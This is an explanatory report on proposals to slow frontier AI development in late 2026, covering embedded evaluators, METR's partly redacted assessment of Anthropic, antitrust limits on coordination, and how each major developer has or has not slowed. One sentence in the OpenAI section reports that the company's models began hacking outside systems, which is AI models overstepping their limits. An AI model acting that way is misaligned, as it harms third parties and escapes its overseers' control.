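Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any promise about pace. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, someone inside the company should notice it speeding up sooner than rivals waiting for its next release.

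Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and an earlier assessment shows how hard their job will be. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

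The explanation is believable, and it reveals a problem, because the best evidence that a company has slowed down may include the methods its rivals most want to copy. An evaluator can avoid exposing those methods by seeing everything and publishing only a verdict, such as whether the company stayed under a limit, but then the rivals have to trust the evaluator. METR made this easier by securing the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

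In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. He points out that bank supervisors can do their work because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay evaluators at a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn to apply for jobs at the company, but if the industry pays them properly, it is paying its own inspectors. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen taking large fees from Enron while approving its misleading accounts.

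Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. That is true of any voluntary scheme. A voluntary evaluator can't stop a developer, but revoking its access can warn rivals. OpenAI, for example, would be suspicious if Anthropic removed METR the week before a big training run. Amodei's November principles answer part of Karpf's objection, since the law would require the evaluators and let licensed testers block a model.

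### May rivals agree to go slower?

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between rival companies to release fewer or weaker products is close to what the law is meant to prevent.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement between rivals to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that members could not bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

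Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of a shared slowdown. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on research. They settled without admitting guilt and agreed not to do it again. An outsider could have trouble distinguishing that kind of agreement from one between AI companies that really were slowing down to work on safety.

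Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, but Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on the kind of coordination. Companies can usually share safety research, report incidents to each other and hire the same auditors without much legal risk. An agreement not to train a model above some limit is much riskier.

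A company can also slow down by itself and explain why. Pachocki suggested that laboratories could each adopt common limits, which is legally safer than signing a contract with a competitor. But this works only if they really decide separately. If executives settle the limits at one of their regular meetings and then each announce them, a court may still find that they made an agreement.

The White House accord doesn't solve the antitrust problem. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't escape the Sherman Act by showing that federal officials knew about their scheme and went along with it. Congress can grant an exemption, or it can set the limit by law so that the companies don't need an agreement. The companies are free to lobby together for either, as the employees did in July.

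### Companies that stay out

If only the current leaders agree to slow down, other developers can catch up, as xAI could have done under the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. American companies' lead over China limits how long they could keep to such an agreement, but a new American competitor would create the same problem.

Amodei's law would help with domestic newcomers because it would apply to any company near the frontier. A new developer could grow freely until it approached a capability threshold, and would then have to meet the same safety conditions as everyone else. It might catch up, but it couldn't legally overtake the others by neglecting safety, as it could under a voluntary agreement.

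The leaders could instead ask Nvidia to refuse chips to anyone who wouldn't sign. Nvidia signed the accord, and very few companies make such chips. But a joint refusal to supply a competitor can break competition law too, and Nvidia would lose sales if its customers bought less. According to Parekh, Nvidia's Huang disagreed with Amodei's plan in September, while the heads of the laboratories and Microsoft's Nadella supported it.

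Outsiders may also benefit from research that members do but don't use. Larsen and colleagues point out that a limit on perplexity would leave companies free to keep inventing better training methods, which would accumulate unused. A spy or a departing employee could take them to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on those methods as well, though such research would be harder to check than a training run.

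### Has anyone slowed down?

Since 12 September the developers have done the following:

| Developer | Faster or as before | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | | Postponed its next pretraining run, added a 14-day wait and paused general releases of new frontier models |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google | Announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks | |
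| SpaceXAI | Released Grok 4.7 less than two weeks after Musk's endorsement | Grok 4.8 is late |

The releases are weak evidence of whether developers are slowing down, because a model that came out in October was mostly finished before anyone endorsed a slowdown. If developers did slow down in the autumn, the effect would show up in the releases of 2027. Announcements about future training are available now, but only Anthropic has made detailed ones.

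Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Parekh reports Amodei's explanation that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will use the time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior researchers. It won't make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei says these steps show that Anthropic believes in its principles.

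If Anthropic is three months ahead, giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice of almost half its lead. But by Lifland's estimate, it may give the world only a few extra days. Amodei also calls the steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, to $98.85. One morning's trading is some evidence, though weak, against the idea that the stock market makes any restraint impossible.

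OpenAI has been less consistent. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in late September, then released that model's successor about seven weeks later. On 29 September, the day its president signed the accord, it presented products meant to make AI agents more independent. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during Altman's speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman has delayed OpenAI's public offering until the company can "make confident safety decisions", but it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may ease the pressure to grow, but it doesn't by itself slow any training.

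Google has announced no comparable delay. Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's plan in September, but Google released models faster than any other developer that autumn. Many of those releases probably came from a backlog.

SpaceXAI has changed least. Musk made no commitment when he said "Dario is right", and Grok 4.7 came out the same month. He has since signed the accord, which obliges his company, at least morally, to accept an outside auditor. Grok 4.8 is late, but nothing suggests that Musk held it back for safety, and SpaceXAI is still training Grok 5. SpaceX is also renting more and more chips to rival developers, which helps them go faster.

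### The case against letting the companies lead

Sacks suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it against competitors. He dared them to slow down by themselves, and wrote that if they didn't, it would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election trick.

This is a useful test of sincerity, and by November Anthropic had partly passed it. But failing it would not prove bad faith, because a company may sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to slow down alone, just as a person can support a tax without sending extra money to the government.

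Some of Amodei's proposals would suit a large company, since Anthropic can afford audits and risk assessments that a start-up may not be able to. But a capability threshold would hurt the leaders most, because it stops whoever reaches it first while the rest catch up. A company trying to shut out competitors would have little reason to propose one. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they have obeyed the rules. An industry writing rules to benefit itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much of the essay, strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

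Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but still thinks he shouldn't decide. He argues that Amodei has consistently called for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and that Amodei's proposals are open to revision whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and thinks the agency could already do far more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Karpf's objection holds even if every proposal is good, because the developers have so far chosen the yardsticks, the first evaluators and the length of the waiting period, with little say from people outside the industry.

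Other critics want a binding halt. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A halt has a practical advantage over pacing because it requires fewer judgements. Inspectors who found a huge training run under way wouldn't have to calculate the model's perplexity or decide whether it was significantly better than the last one. A halt would also apply to SpaceXAI and Google whether or not they felt ready.

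But a halt would end useful work along with dangerous work, and it would need at least as much political support as a speed limit, which doesn't have enough yet either. AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party takes control of both houses in January 2027. Unless Trump changes his mind, they will need two-thirds of each house to override his veto.
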